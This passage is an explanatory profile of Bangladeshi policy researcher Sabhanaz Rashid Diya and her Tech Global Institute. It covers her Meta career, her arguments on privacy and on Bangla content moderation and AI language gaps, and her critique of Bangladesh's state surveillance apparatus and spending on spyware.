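# Sabhanaz Rashid Diya on platform and AI governance from the Global South

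## Who is Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, and what does the Tech Global Institute do?

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya is a Bangladeshi policy researcher who writes about how technology companies and governments run the internet in poorer countries. She was a newspaper journalist in Dhaka before she headed public policy for Bangladesh at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. She then founded the Tech Global Institute, a nonprofit that she directs. She has argued publicly about how platforms treat languages such as Bangla, the privacy of poor people, state surveillance, elections, and who writes international rules for AI.

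Most of this falls under what researchers call platform governance, meaning the rules, staff, software and laws that decide what people can see and do on services such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Companies write some of these rules, and states add others by passing laws or pressuring the companies. The part users notice most is content moderation, in which a platform looks for posts that break its rules and removes them, labels them or shows them to fewer people. Software does much of the searching and human reviewers take many of the harder cases, so the result depends on how well both handle the language of the post.

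"Global South" means the low- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Diya and her institute often say "Global Majority" instead, to stress that most of the world's people live there. Both terms cover countries with very different governments and markets, so a finding about Facebook in Bangladesh may not hold in Brazil.

Diya writes most about Bangladesh, which Sheikh Hasina, leader of the Awami League, governed from January 2009 to August 2024. Student-led protests broke out in July 2024, the state cracked down, and at least 1,400 people died, according to Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026). Hasina fled to India, and a Bangladeshi court later tried her in absentia and sentenced her to death. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus ran the country until the parliamentary election of 12 February 2026, which brought in a government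 led by the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Awami League's old rival.

### Journalism, Berkeley and advisory work

Diya spent 14 years at The Daily Star, an English-language newspaper in Dhaka, as a reporter, then a sub-editor and columnist, according to The Business Standard's 2020 career profile, *Know about Facebook's Bangladesh affairs officer Sabhanaz Rashid*. The Daily Star's list of her articles, *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya*, includes "How Much Can the Government See?", published on 6 April 2017. Her interest in surveillance therefore predates both her job at Facebook, which she joined three years later, and the uprising that brought down Hasina seven years later.

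Several of her other early articles are based on data. In September 2017 she mapped the arrival of Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, with one dot for every 600 people. In February 2019, after a fire in Dhaka's Chawkbazar district killed at least 67 people, she looked at the trend in fires and blamed lapses in government action. "The Future of Digital is Human", an essay from January 2020, begins with a woman who dreads going to her phone company's service centre.

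She was an organiser as well as a writer. In 2006 she founded the One Degree Initiative Foundation, which mentored people aged 16 to 25 and helped them set up public service projects. In *Beyond the Classroom Walls*, an early profile in The Daily Star, she said that taking part in society was often as simple as voting or "thinking twice before clicking LIKE on Facebook". She was then asking users to be more careful, while her institute would later focus instead on the people who design the product.

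She has a master's degree in public policy from the University of California, Berkeley, where she concentrated on data science and technology policy. The Business Standard reported that by 2020 she had advised or worked with governments in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the United States on subjects that included big data and privacy rules. Her clients and employers included the Gates Foundation, the World Bank, the American Civil Liberties Union, the US Department of Defense and Google. *Sabhanz Rashid Diya*, a 2024 speaker biography from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum (APrIGF), also mentions work on national security and encryption. She had therefore worked with both a civil liberties group and a defence ministry before she joined Facebook, and she brought experience of working with governments to her later criticism of state surveillance.

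### The post at Facebook

Facebook advertised for a public policy manager for Bangladesh in July 2019 and appointed Diya in April 2020, according to *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya made Facebook's Bangladesh affairs officer* (2020), a report on the news site banglanews24. The appointment became public on 7 September 2020, after a three-hour video meeting between Facebook's regional headquarters in Singapore and Mustafa Jabbar, Bangladesh's minister of posts and telecommunications.

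Press accounts of that day describe her job in two different ways. Banglanews24 placed her in the company's public policy department. Another Dhaka news site, bdnews24.com, ran the headline *Facebook appoints Bangla-speaking Bangladeshi content supervisor* (2020) and reported that Facebook had hired her to administer Bangladeshi content and settle problems quickly. "We can communicate with her very easily and get responses very quickly," Jabbar told reporters. South Asia Monitor's longer version, *Facebook appoints Bangla-speaking Bangladeshi content supervisor* (2020), adds that he and the company had discussed "hassle-free content evaluation" for complaints from Bangladesh, with no third party involved. The news agency UNB, working from a government handout, reported that he also asked Facebook to keep out material on militancy, terrorism and pornography that went against the country's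 culture.

All of this comes from the government's side. It is good evidence that a minister hoped for a direct contact who could have posts removed, but weak evidence of what Facebook had hired her to do.

A country policy head normally has less power than Jabbar's remarks suggest. When a regulator asks Meta to remove a post, company staff first check it against Meta's worldwide rules and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. If the post breaks only local law, Meta may hide it only in that country, or it may refuse the request. Moderation and legal teams also take part in these decisions. The policy head explains the demand to them and tells them what is at stake locally, such as whether the post is incitement or a joke about a minister. The policy head then takes the answer back to officials, who may not like it.

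A policy team also lobbies. It reads draft laws, argues for changes and tries to keep the company on good terms with the state. Blavatnik School of Government's *Aïda Ndiaye*, a profile of a Facebook policy employee, describes another side of this work, in which she helped the company understand French-speaking Africa and the regulations there that helped or hindered internet access. The Oxford Internet Institute lists government relations, content governance, privacy and transparency among the responsibilities of Diya's teams, and APrIGF adds hate speech, competition and AI.

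The state news agency BSS reported that police in Dhaka have talked to another Meta employee, a law enforcement outreach officer for Bangladesh and India, about takedowns and their difficulties in obtaining user data. The American democracy watchdog Freedom House found in *Freedom on the Net 2022* that the authorities frequently arrested online critics under the Digital Security Act, and that draft laws would leave Bangladeshi users' data even more exposed. A company that hands over a Bangladeshi account holder's details may therefore be helping to put a critic in jail.

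The most awkward feature of the job is that the same person manages relations with the government and has a say in how the company applies its rules to the government's friends and enemies. Ankhi Das, who held the equivalent post in neighbouring India, left in October 2020 after a controversy over her opposition to enforcing hate-speech rules against right-wing leaders, according to Daily Excelsior's *Facebook India Appoints Former IAS Officer Rajiv Aggarwal*. Her case, from the year Facebook hired Diya, is not evidence about Diya's conduct, but it shows how heavily government relations can weigh against enforcing the rules.

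The same tension was visible after she had moved on. By 21 March 2024, Rujan Sarwar was Meta's head of public policy for Bangladesh, and he joined a delegation to the telecommunications regulator, the BTRC. The Daily Star's *BTRC asks Meta to tackle misinformation on its platform* (2024) reports that the regulator's chairman asked for stronger action against rumours and misinformation. The Business Standard's *Meta delegation meets BTRC chairman* reports that, at the same meeting, the delegation thanked him for making Meta's operations in the country easier.

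The demands continued after Hasina's fall. During later unrest, the regulator wrote to Meta that slow removals were letting people organise more violence and that the company had no office in Bangladesh, according to The Daily Star's *Govt urges Meta to act against violence-inciting content amid unrest*. It wanted stricter and faster enforcement and better moderation in Bangla, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International warns Meta policies may fuel violence in Bangladesh*. Amnesty International, which has no interest in protecting ministers, also called for Meta to act in time, after misleading and inflammatory posts increased before the 2026 election. A request for faster removal can therefore come from a government that wants to silence critics or from people trying to prevent a mob attack, and a large part of a good policy head's job is to tell the two apart, even though the regulator's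 letter will sometimes be worded much the same in both cases.

The job may have shaped Diya's later criticism. It would have taught her things that an outside researcher can hardly learn, such as what government demands look like when they arrive, which arguments persuade staff at headquarters, and how much attention a country like Bangladesh gets when staff are short. This inside knowledge is a real advantage, but readers can seldom check claims that rest on it.

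Her job at Meta could also bias her judgment in more than one direction. If Meta moderated Bangla badly while she was there, she has a reason to blame headquarters and its budgets, because she was one of the people whose job was to press for better moderation. She may also keep some sympathy for her former colleagues. Someone who has had to handle a minister's requests about content might well distrust state regulation more than an ordinary user would. These are guesses based on the nature of the job, and nothing here establishes her motives, but they are worth considering when she assigns blame between companies and states.

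The Daily Star lists no articles by Diya between her remembrance of her old school principal on 26 May 2020, the month after Facebook appointed her, and "Don't the poor have a right to privacy?" on 28 January 2024. Since then she has written there about political reform, surveillance and the satellite internet service Starlink.

### The Tech Global Institute

The institute's stated purpose is to close "equity and accountability gaps" in how people design and govern technology, on behalf of the Global South. The quote is from the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024), which announced the institute's admission on 11 July 2024. The initiative is an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors that works on free expression and privacy. Facebook, Diya's former employer, has been a member since 2013. The announcement lists three themes for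 the institute's work: platform accountability, "responsible and inclusive" AI, and global internet governance. It also describes a network of over 90 experts in 26 cities, though that figure doesn't show how many people work at the institute.

The institute explained its thinking more fully in its 2024–25 call for fellows, which Isaac O (2024) reposted in *Call for Applications*. It argued that earlier efforts had targeted specific harms, whereas it wanted to examine the assumptions behind the policies and products that produce them. It also held that a decade of policy debate had mostly left out the communities concerned. On this view, when a platform fails Bangla speakers, the problem begins with what its designers assumed about their users, before any individual bad decision.

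The fellowship shows how the institute tries to act on this. It offered six people a paid, remote research project lasting six months, typically at 16 to 20 hours a week. Every fellow got the same flat payment wherever they lived. They were to work with community organisations on a local or regional problem and produce white papers, articles or workshops. In its call for applications, the institute encouraged people with little technical experience to apply if they had a history of "impactful work against large corporations or advancing state accountability". The institute is an advocacy organisation that does research, and it recruits partly for commitment. Its findings may be sound, but a reader should look at how it reached them.

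The institute has surveyed users, and in August 2025 it published a 70-page study of Bangladesh's spending on surveillance technology, which the news site Dhaka Stream covered. Much of its other work seeks a say in the rules that diplomats and officials write. CADE's *Tech Global Institute submission to the OHCHR on digital surveillance* summarises evidence on Bangladesh and India that the institute sent to the UN human rights office, and CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* summarises its recommendations to a UN dialogue on AI. In July 2025 Shumaila Shahani, the institute's policy and advocacy lead, wrote to the two ambassadors in charge of WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of its World Summit on the Information Society. She proposed a separate online consultation for people from the Global South and offered to convene it. The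 institute also belongs to the Global South Alliance, a group of digital rights organisations that Tech Economy lists.

Several of its staff publish under their own names, and their views are not necessarily Diya's. The most prolific is Shahzeb Mahmood, a barrister and its head of research. He has written for The Daily Star since 2021, first about a draft data protection law and later about internet shutdowns and what he called a "digital police state". He and Diya co-wrote one article, "Revolution to reform", published on 8 August 2024, three days after Hasina fled. In *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025), the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) cites him on the legal powers behind surveillance.

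Other staff and fellows work beyond Bangladesh. Disha Verma, a lawyer by training who studies how Indian authorities use AI, leads the Asia programmes, according to Ashoka University's *Disha Verma*. Muthuri Kathure, formerly of Mozilla and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, has led policy work in Africa since January 2025, according to The Org's *Muthuri Kathure*. This breadth matters because the organisation speaks of the whole Global South, while its founder's deepest experience is of one country and one company.

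The institute also has ties to The Daily Star, which often publishes its work. Zarif Faiaz, who edits the paper's technology section, is a fellow of the institute, as the paper discloses in *Zarif Faiaz*. Diya spent 14 years at the paper. None of this is improper, but the paper's coverage of the institute's studies does not count for much as independent confirmation.

Diya holds several positions outside the institute that give her a regular part in policy discussions, which tend to leave out the people she argues for. The Org's *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya* lists her as a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society, and as a senior fellow in global AI governance at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It also lists her as a member of the advisory network of the Freedom Online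 Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. She was one of 13 advisers to a Global Network Initiative project for the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, according to the initiative's *Our Advisors for MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

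## Why does she think platforms and AI products serve the Global South badly?

Like her institute, Diya mostly blames the people who design the products. In *Don’t the poor have a right to privacy?*, her 2024 essay in The Daily Star, she argued that companies build for the habits of people in rich Western countries, and that when people elsewhere struggle with the products, they are told the problem is their own lack of knowledge.

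### The privacy essay

Diya begins with a common joke that Bangla has no word for "privacy". The nearest one, *goponiyota*, is closer to "confidentiality". She rejects the conclusion some people draw from this, that Bangladeshis don't expect much privacy. Many people in South Asia also share phones with relatives, but she doesn't take that as evidence of low expectations either. Researchers attribute phone sharing to economic and cultural causes, and a woman who can't afford her own phone may still mind her husband reading her messages.

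Her evidence comes from a trip to southern Bangladesh, where she met women in savings circles, small groups whose members put money aside together. They included housewives, farmers and garment workers, and some shared a phone with a husband or parent. Almost all told her they wanted more privacy, such as a phone of their own or a safer way to send money. Most used Facebook, TikTok or the messaging app Imo. They feared abuse on these apps, and they feared that reporting it would give the police access to all their data.

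Diya doesn't report how many women she met or what she asked them, and few people would tell a visitor that they want less privacy. Her conversations therefore can't show how common the women's fears are. They are still good evidence against the claim that people who share phones don't care about privacy, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it.

Social media firms record what people do on their platforms and on other websites, and use it to choose the advertisements, posts and suggested friends each person sees. Public pressure has led to some better protections, but Diya thinks these have done little for people outside Western democracies. Companies write their privacy policies for fluent readers of English, and translation doesn't solve this if the policy describes a way of using technology that the reader doesn't share. A policy about "your device", for example, leaves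 it unclear what a woman can control on a phone that belongs to her husband. Diya also calls features like "Why Am I Seeing this Ad?" opaque and unsuited to the context.

The largest claim in the essay rests on a study by her own institute, which surveyed social media users in 19 countries, including Bangladesh. Of those surveyed, 89% indicated that they did not understand platforms' privacy policies or product features. Diya doesn't give the sample size, the wording of the question, or how the institute found its respondents. An online poll, for instance, would probably miss many of the women in the savings circles. Because of the "or", the 89% might also include people who can block a stranger but can't follow a privacy policy.

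More importantly, she reports no comparable figure for rich countries. Plenty of people in Germany or the United States don't understand privacy policies either. The survey suggests the problem is widespread, but it can't show that companies serve the Global South worse.

Diya also cites studies of apps without comparing the results with those for apps aimed at Europeans. One study covered 23 of the most popular health apps and found that all of them allowed tracking of users' behaviour and 87% shared data with third parties. Another found security risks in 72% of 224 finance and loan apps aimed at customers in Africa and Asia.

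She argues that the same product might do more harm in Bangladesh because people there lack the institutions that protect users in richer democracies. The state itself had leaked citizens' identity records, so someone whose data an app had misused could not count on officials to help. This seems the stronger form of her argument, because it holds even if companies treat all their users equally badly.

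Diya writes that attempts to reduce these harms usually try to change how people behave, when companies should change their products' design to suit people. She also objects that projects for the poor justify good design by its economic benefits. She wants companies and governments to give poor people's rights the same weight as their incomes.

### Her earlier essay and the case for training users

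Diya had made part of this argument four years earlier, in *The Future of Digital is Human*. Rafia dreads visiting her phone company's service centre, where she has to type her number into a kiosk to join the queue. Twice, someone read it over her shoulder and later rang her at night with obscene comments. A designer who spent a day watching women use the kiosk might well have noticed the risk. Diya wanted technology companies to do this kind of research and to hire anthropologists, psychologists and other social scientists as well as engineers.

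In 2020, however, she also wanted more training for users. She cited an experiment with bKash, a Bangladeshi mobile payment service, in which researchers translated the menu into Bangla and spent 30 to 45 minutes teaching people to send and receive money. Participants were 48 percentage points more likely than the control group to have an active account. Because the researchers combined teaching with translation, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that the 2024 essay is a little too critical of efforts to change what users do. Half an hour of teaching costs a company little, and the company can offer it while fixing the menu.

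### What she would change

Bangladesh was drafting a data protection law when Diya wrote the 2024 essay, and she wanted it to require changes to the products themselves. Companies would have to write simpler terms, with visual cues for people who read little. They would also have to split consent into parts, whereas users now typically press one button to accept everything. A payment app, for example, would ask separately to see the user's location, read their contacts and pass their data to advertisers, and the user could agree to one and refuse another. But people who face many requests tend to accept them all without reading, as happens with cookie banners on European websites.

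She also wanted companies and government agencies to run complaint systems that had clear deadlines and that anyone could use, regardless of technical knowledge. The women in the savings circles could then report abuse to the company without handing their phones to the police.

But abusers can file complaints too. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes such complaints against people preserving records of the July 2024 uprising. A Facebook page called Network-71 announced that it would try to get content removed from one archive, The Red July. Waves of false copyright claims reportedly arrived soon after such threats, and Meta's automated appeals gave the archivists little help. A deadline alone would have pushed Meta to act on the false claims faster. Diya's remedy also needs reviewers who read Bangla and can recognise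 when copyright claims are part of a political campaign.

Her remaining suggestion is phones with several user profiles, like the separate accounts on a family computer, so that people could share a phone and still keep their own apps and messages. This is probably the clearest example of what she means by changing the design, though it would not protect a woman whose husband insists on knowing her password.

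### Content moderation

Diya set out her views on moderation in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms in the Global South*, an opinion article from February 2024. A cheapfake is a picture, video or recording altered with basic tools, for example by joining two clips. At the time, Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only deepfakes, which are made with AI. Platforms argued that their other policies could deal with cheapfakes, but Diya replied that enforcement becomes inconsistent and arbitrary without one policy for all manipulated media. She also thought platforms relied too heavily on technical signs of tampering and on spoken or written words, and so overlooked facial cues and graphics laid over a picture.

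She wanted platforms to judge a post by the harm it could do, whichever tool its maker used. This is sensible, but harder than looking for traces of AI editing, which software can do with a video from any country. To judge whether the video could start a riot in a Bangladeshi town, a reviewer has to understand the caption, recognise the people and know what has happened there recently. Her proposal would make platforms depend more on local knowledge and language, where she says their detection tools have long lagged.

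Diya said that even a prominent warning label on an altered video may fail to prevent violence, partly because people believe what suits them and partly because most labels are in English. She was also cautious about hidden markers, since they could help an authoritarian government identify a dissident who made a video.

Other researchers have looked more closely at money and staff. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) examines automated moderation in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training software. It describes companies as having little financial reason to invest in less profitable markets, and repeats a 2021 report that 87% of Meta's spending against misinformation went to the United States. That figure is old and excludes other moderation work, such as removing hate speech, so it is weak evidence of what Meta spends on Bangla now.

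*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared moderation in four low-resource languages, none of them Bangla. It found that companies often have moderators from one country review posts from a whole region, despite differences in dialect and context. This could also be a problem for Bangla, because people speak it in both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. A reviewer from Kolkata would understand the words of a post from Dhaka but might miss an insult that depends on Bangladeshi politics.

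Meta has partly accepted the criticism. Around June 2022 Nawab Osman, who led its work on counter-terrorism and dangerous organisations in Asia Pacific, met Bangladeshi journalists online. According to The Financial Express' *Meta hires local experts to prevent hate speech through Facebook in Bangladesh*, the company had hired Bangladeshis who knew the language, culture and market. Osman argued that extremism on Facebook reflected conditions in the country but admitted that Meta needed to do more. The company also consults academics and human rights experts about its rules. Speakers at a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input* named language and cultural context among the difficulties, and the platform kept the final decision.

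How much the Bangladeshi experts help depends on how many there are and how much they have to read. Amnesty International has asked Meta about its staffing for Bangla moderation. On 10 February 2026, two days before the election, Amnesty wrote to Meta to ask about safeguards, and Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks allowed.

Two months earlier, on 18 December 2025, mobs attacked the offices of The Daily Star and another leading newspaper, Prothom Alo. The Daily Star and the fact-checking group Dismislab found that threats against both papers had circulated on social media for months, and they traced a direct link from the online incitement to the attacks. The Daily Star was investigating an attack on itself, so it helps that Dismislab also looked into the case. In its letter to Meta, the telecommunications regulator complained that Meta had not promptly answered several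 urgent requests, according to DigiBangla Tech's *BTRC Flags Meta Delays Over Violent Facebook Content*.

### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would moderate less. It would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and use "community notes", comments that ordinary users write and rate beneath a post. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created, according to Dawn's *Meta scales back fact-checking* (2025). Meta was then using fact-checks from about 80 organisations worldwide, and one of its executives said it had no plan "for now" to end the programme outside the United States.

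However, Meta loosened its speech rules worldwide. NPR (2025) reported that users may now call women "household objects or property". Meta argued that people should be free to post what a politician can say in the US Congress.

Removing fewer posts has some benefit for Bangla speakers, because software that reads a language badly removes innocent posts as well as missing dangerous ones. After the attacks on the two newspapers, though, the missed dangerous posts look like the more urgent problem in Bangladesh. Meta also took its standard from the American legislature and applied it to users everywhere.

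In *How Zuckerberg Reminded Everyone That Meta Doesn’t Care about the Global Majority*, Mohan, Jahin and Mahmood (2025) made a detailed case against the changes. Mahmood works at Diya's institute, but Diya was not a co-author. The three co-authors expected Meta to extend community notes to other countries and feared that majorities would control the notes. In Bangladesh, where Bengalis make up 98% of the population, indigenous people in the Chittagong Hill Tracts could hardly outvote them. Fact-checkers also know local meanings, for example that people in India associate "gau rakshak", literally "cow protector", with religious vigilantes.

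Their statistical argument is weaker. Meta later restored only about 3% of the 172,550 posts it demoted after fact-checks, which they take as a sign that fact-checkers make few errors. But many people whose posts Meta wrongly demotes never appeal, and the figures come from a report that Meta publishes under European Union law, so they don't measure accuracy in Bangla. The three writers concede that no study has shown either method to work better in the Global South.

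### Why software works worse in Bangla

Diya told WIRED for *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024) that programs that claim to detect AI-written text often flag non-native speakers' English as AI-written "because they weren't trained on certain data". A Bangladeshi student who wrote her own essay could therefore be accused of cheating. Deepfake detectors are similarly weak on faces and languages that were rare in their training data.

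For Bangla, the trouble starts with a shortage of text. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns a language from enormous numbers of examples. Bangla has roughly 300 million speakers but much less text online than English. Slator's *Three Things to Help Improve Low-Resource Language AI, According to Stanford* notes that Vietnamese and Hausa are also low-resource despite their many speakers. Moderation software depends on labelled data, which is especially scarce. To teach a program to recognise hate speech, people who know the language have to mark thousands of posts as hateful or harmless.

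The shortage of training data in regional languages may be easing. Aindriya, a researcher interviewed by BehanBox, pointed out that people now write messages and make videos in these languages all the time, and she thought the main obstacle was now a lack of political will. This fits Diya's focus on companies' choices. However, much of the new material is in private messages, which companies should not simply take for training.

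Bangla also takes more computation to process than English. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from very small pieces and repeatedly joins the pair that appears most often in a large collection of text. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens while Bangla words stay in fragments. The English word "language" will usually be one token. Its Bangla equivalent, ভাষা (*bhasha*), has four characters, so a tokenizer with a token for each character but none for longer pieces would need four tokens.

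*300 Million Speakers, Yet AI Calls It "Low-Resource"?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates that Bangla often needs three to five times as many tokens as English for the same idea. For example, at an invented price of $1 per million tokens, a platform that checks 100 million English posts a day, each 100 tokens long, would pay $10,000 a day. If Bangla needed four times as many tokens, checking the same number of equivalent Bangla posts would cost $40,000, in a market where the platform probably earns less from each user. Because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, it could also take in only about a quarter as much Bangla. Developers can reduce the difference by building the tokenizer from more Bangla text.

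Developers also need tests in a language to find a model's mistakes in it. *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban* (2025), a survey of research on South Asia's more than 650 languages, found that researchers were overlooking both models for these languages and the evaluation of those models. For *SOMAJGYAAN*, Rahman, Mazumder and colleagues wrote 4,234 multiple-choice questions in Bangla at five levels of difficulty, drawing on sources that include Bangladesh's national curriculum. A model that produces fluent Bangla can still fail such a test if it has little information about the country.

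This limits one popular remedy, translating English training material. *BanglaLlama* (2026) introduced five open-source Bangla models and 224,000 translated examples of instructions and answers. Translated examples can teach a model to follow requests in Bangla, but they will mostly cover the topics of the English originals.

In March 2025, AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages, showed "significant performance disparities" between English and most of those languages, according to RESET's *How AI’s Failure on Linguistic Diversity is Deepening Global Inequality*. Bangla's gap with English is probably smaller, because it has more speakers and more written text than most of the African languages tested. Researchers interviewed by Stanford (2025) expected inequalities to grow as people who work in English gained more from AI.

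It is hard to tell whether the gap between Bangla and English is closing. The best models have improved a great deal since early 2025, very likely in Bangla as well, but the gap could remain if their English has improved just as much. To find out, someone would have to ask each new generation of models the same questions in both languages. Even if the gap closed in the best models, Facebook users might not benefit quickly, because a platform that checks huge numbers of posts has a strong reason to use smaller, cheaper models.

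## What does she say about surveillance and speech laws in Bangladesh?

Diya trusts the Bangladeshi state with people's data no more than she trusts technology companies. Her main statement on this is *Beyond the Shadows*, an essay that The Daily Star published on 10 October 2024, two months after Hasina fled. Campaigners then wanted the interim government to repeal the Cyber Security Act 2023, which restricted online speech and let officers demand a suspect's data from phone and internet companies without clear judicial oversight. They also wanted it to dismantle the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC). The NTMC had intercepted calls, blocked services and collected private data, and critics linked it to arrests of dissidents and enforced disappearances.

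Diya didn't oppose the demands to repeal the act and shut the agency, but she thought it a mistake to look only at one law and one agency. In her view, surveillance also rested on exceptions in the constitution, many other laws, several police and military agencies, private suppliers and foreign counterterrorism aid. If she is right, a government could meet both demands and still continue its surveillance.

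### How the agencies' powers grew

Her history begins with the attacks of 11 September 2001. American and allied intelligence agencies had traditionally watched foreign armies. After the attacks, they began looking for terrorists among ordinary people, and they saw Muslim-majority countries such as Bangladesh as likely recruiting grounds. Bangladesh set up the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB) in 2004, initially as a counterterrorism unit, and passed an Anti-Terrorism Act in 2009. It later added a police counterterrorism unit and a financial intelligence unit.

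Bangladesh faced a real terrorist threat. Attackers killed several bloggers between 2013 and 2015, and gunmen attacked the Holey Artisan Bakery in Dhaka in 2016. Police and military intelligence extended their monitoring to blogs and social media. Diya objects that measures against terrorists spread to everyone else. She says the agencies came to collect bank details, phone records, facial recognition data from street cameras and records of border crossings.

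In 2013 the government put the NTMC under the home ministry, relying on sections 97 and 97A of the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulation Act, which Diya thinks it read far too broadly. The stated aim was to catch "militants", and the targets included members of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami and, later, of the Islamist movement Hefazat-e-Islam.

The constitution did little to stop this. Article 43 protects the privacy of correspondence but allows "reasonable restrictions" for purposes such as state security and public order. According to Diya, neither parliament nor the courts had defined "national security" or "public order". If an officer can decide for himself what threatens public order, he can nearly always find a lawful reason to obtain, for example, the phone records of a student planning a large march.

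EUAA's *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025) repeats her point about undefined terms but cites her essay for it, so it isn't separate confirmation. In *How Bangladesh has been building a digital police state* (The Daily Star, August 2025), Shahzeb Mahmood, the institute's head of research, describes a 2019 High Court ruling that routinely collecting phone data without a warrant violated Article 43. The court issued no clear guidelines, and the practice continued.

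The state also conducted surveillance through companies and records that existed for other purposes. Telecom firms must help with "intelligence gathering" or risk losing their licences. Mahmood adds that clause 25 of the 4G licence obliges mobile operators to give security agencies real-time access to user information and to allow bulk interception. Because refusing could end their business, operators are poorly placed to defend their customers. The national ID database links people's identities to their bank accounts, SIM cards and government benefits, and Diya writes that police and intelligence agencies could access it with few controls.

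### What the state bought

Diya cites an investigation that found at least 13 companies selling surveillance services to Bangladesh. An estimated 70% came from Israel, which Bangladesh does not recognise, and they often sold through shell companies in Cyprus, Singapore, Greece or Luxembourg. She also mentions a European Parliament inquiry into about $3.6 million in sales of Israeli-owned spy vehicles and interception devices between 2017 and 2022.

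Her institute published much larger figures in August 2025. *The Digital Police State* estimated that about $190 million was spent on at least 160 surveillance and spyware technologies between 2015 and 2025. The researchers spent a year on the study, using government records, export documents from Cyprus and findings by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that tracks spyware. They treat the total as a minimum because many purchases left no public record. Dhaka Stream reported that at least $40 million went on Israeli-origin technology. That is about a fifth of the total, so Diya's 70% is best read as a share of one list of companies, not of spending.

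The institute also concludes that the state probably used the technology against its opponents, because purchases rose around the elections of 2018 and 2024. The yearly figures only partly support this. Purchases peaked in 2022 at $88.3 million, almost half of the ten-year total, and that year ended a full year before the January 2024 election. The government may have bought early to prepare for the election, or an agency may have just received a large budget. Purchase records can't show whom the agencies watched.

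The Daily Star (2025) separately calculated from import data that the NTMC, the police and RAB had spent Tk 1,382 crore between 2016 and 2024, or roughly $115 million at 2025 exchange rates. Its total would be expected to be lower than the institute's because it covered fewer agencies and years, and only goods under certain customs codes. The newspaper named at least three suppliers with Israeli links.

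The paper also obtained the contract for the NTMC's main system, ILIS, which the American company Yaana Technologies helped to set up for Tk 546.7 crore. The paper's network specialists worked out how it operates. Some devices copy traffic from undersea cables, internet providers and phone networks, then others sort it by app, time and user. Another unit decrypts the connection between a browser and a website, inspects the data, then encrypts it again and sends it on. Even when the agency can't read a message, it can learn which app a person used and when, and build a profile from that.

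The contract also covered tools for breaking into the phone itself. Diya told the paper that the government could hide malware in harmless-looking apps, and that one such program recorded what people typed.

The Daily Star had no information on how many citizens the system had targeted. The NTMC admitted in writing that it had installed ILIS and that some parts were still in use. Because the newspaper has ties to the institute, this admission is the best available confirmation that the equipment exists.

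Diya also told the paper that as many as 22 laws permitted this surveillance, including laws on narcotics, trade and imports. The institute's count included policies as well as laws, and rules that help surveillance only indirectly. In September 2024, Mahmood had spoken of at least four laws and more than a dozen regulatory guidelines. So Bangladesh probably doesn't have 22 separate laws that let an officer tap a phone. But the powers are still spread across many rules, which is a problem for reformers because an agency that loses one power may be able to cite another.

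### Would closing the NTMC be enough?

In August 2024, Transparency International Bangladesh called for the NTMC to be abolished, as did an association of mobile phone customers. A UN report on the 2024 crackdown recommended dissolving both the NTMC and RAB and confining the DGFI, the military intelligence agency, to intelligence work, according to The Daily Star's *State must move away from excessive surveillance*.

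The spending figures mostly support Diya's warning that closing the NTMC would not be enough. The NTMC made a little under half of the purchases by the institute's count, and about 65% in The Daily Star's import data. Closing it would leave the police, RAB and others with tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, including devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. Buying also continued after Hasina fell. Government records show RAB acquired vehicle-mounted interception devices as recently as February 2025.

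However, the NTMC matters more than its share of the money suggests. The police and RAB mostly bought tools to track particular people, while the NTMC built a system to collect everyone's traffic. The UN human rights office found that the other agencies were part of the NTMC's structure and had "extensive and unchecked access" to what it gathered. Closing the NTMC and dismantling its system would therefore limit those agencies too.

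In March 2026, Diya's institute and eight other groups wrote to the new prime minister, Tarique Rahman, in CPJ's *Human Rights Priorities in Bangladesh* (2026). They urged him to disband the NTMC and to repeal or amend the interception powers in the telecommunications act. Making both demands seems better than making either alone, since a new agency could otherwise inherit the old powers.

### The state's case

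The NTMC argued in written answers to The Daily Star that police need interception to investigate crimes and identify suspects, and that countries around the world do the same. Its location system also helps the 999 emergency line and the fire service find victims. When the newspaper asked whether anyone obtained a magistrate's warrant before taking customers' data, the NTMC didn't answer the question, but said that the agencies using its platform complete the "necessary processes at their end".

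Diya accepts part of this case, writing that agencies may have a legitimate basis for access to telecom data if a court approves it, the law defines it narrowly and the purpose is to combat transnational crime. Mahmood likewise says that surveillance is not inherently illegitimate. The disagreement is therefore about who gives permission and how much data the agencies may take. Even with a court order, a system that copies all traffic at the national gateway could hardly meet Diya's standard.

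Her wording leaves open how to treat most murders and kidnappings, which are not transnational but which she presumably doesn't want to exclude. She also doesn't discuss emergencies, when police may need to find a phone within minutes. Other countries often let officers act first in these cases and require approval soon afterwards.

### The data protection draft and the ID leaks

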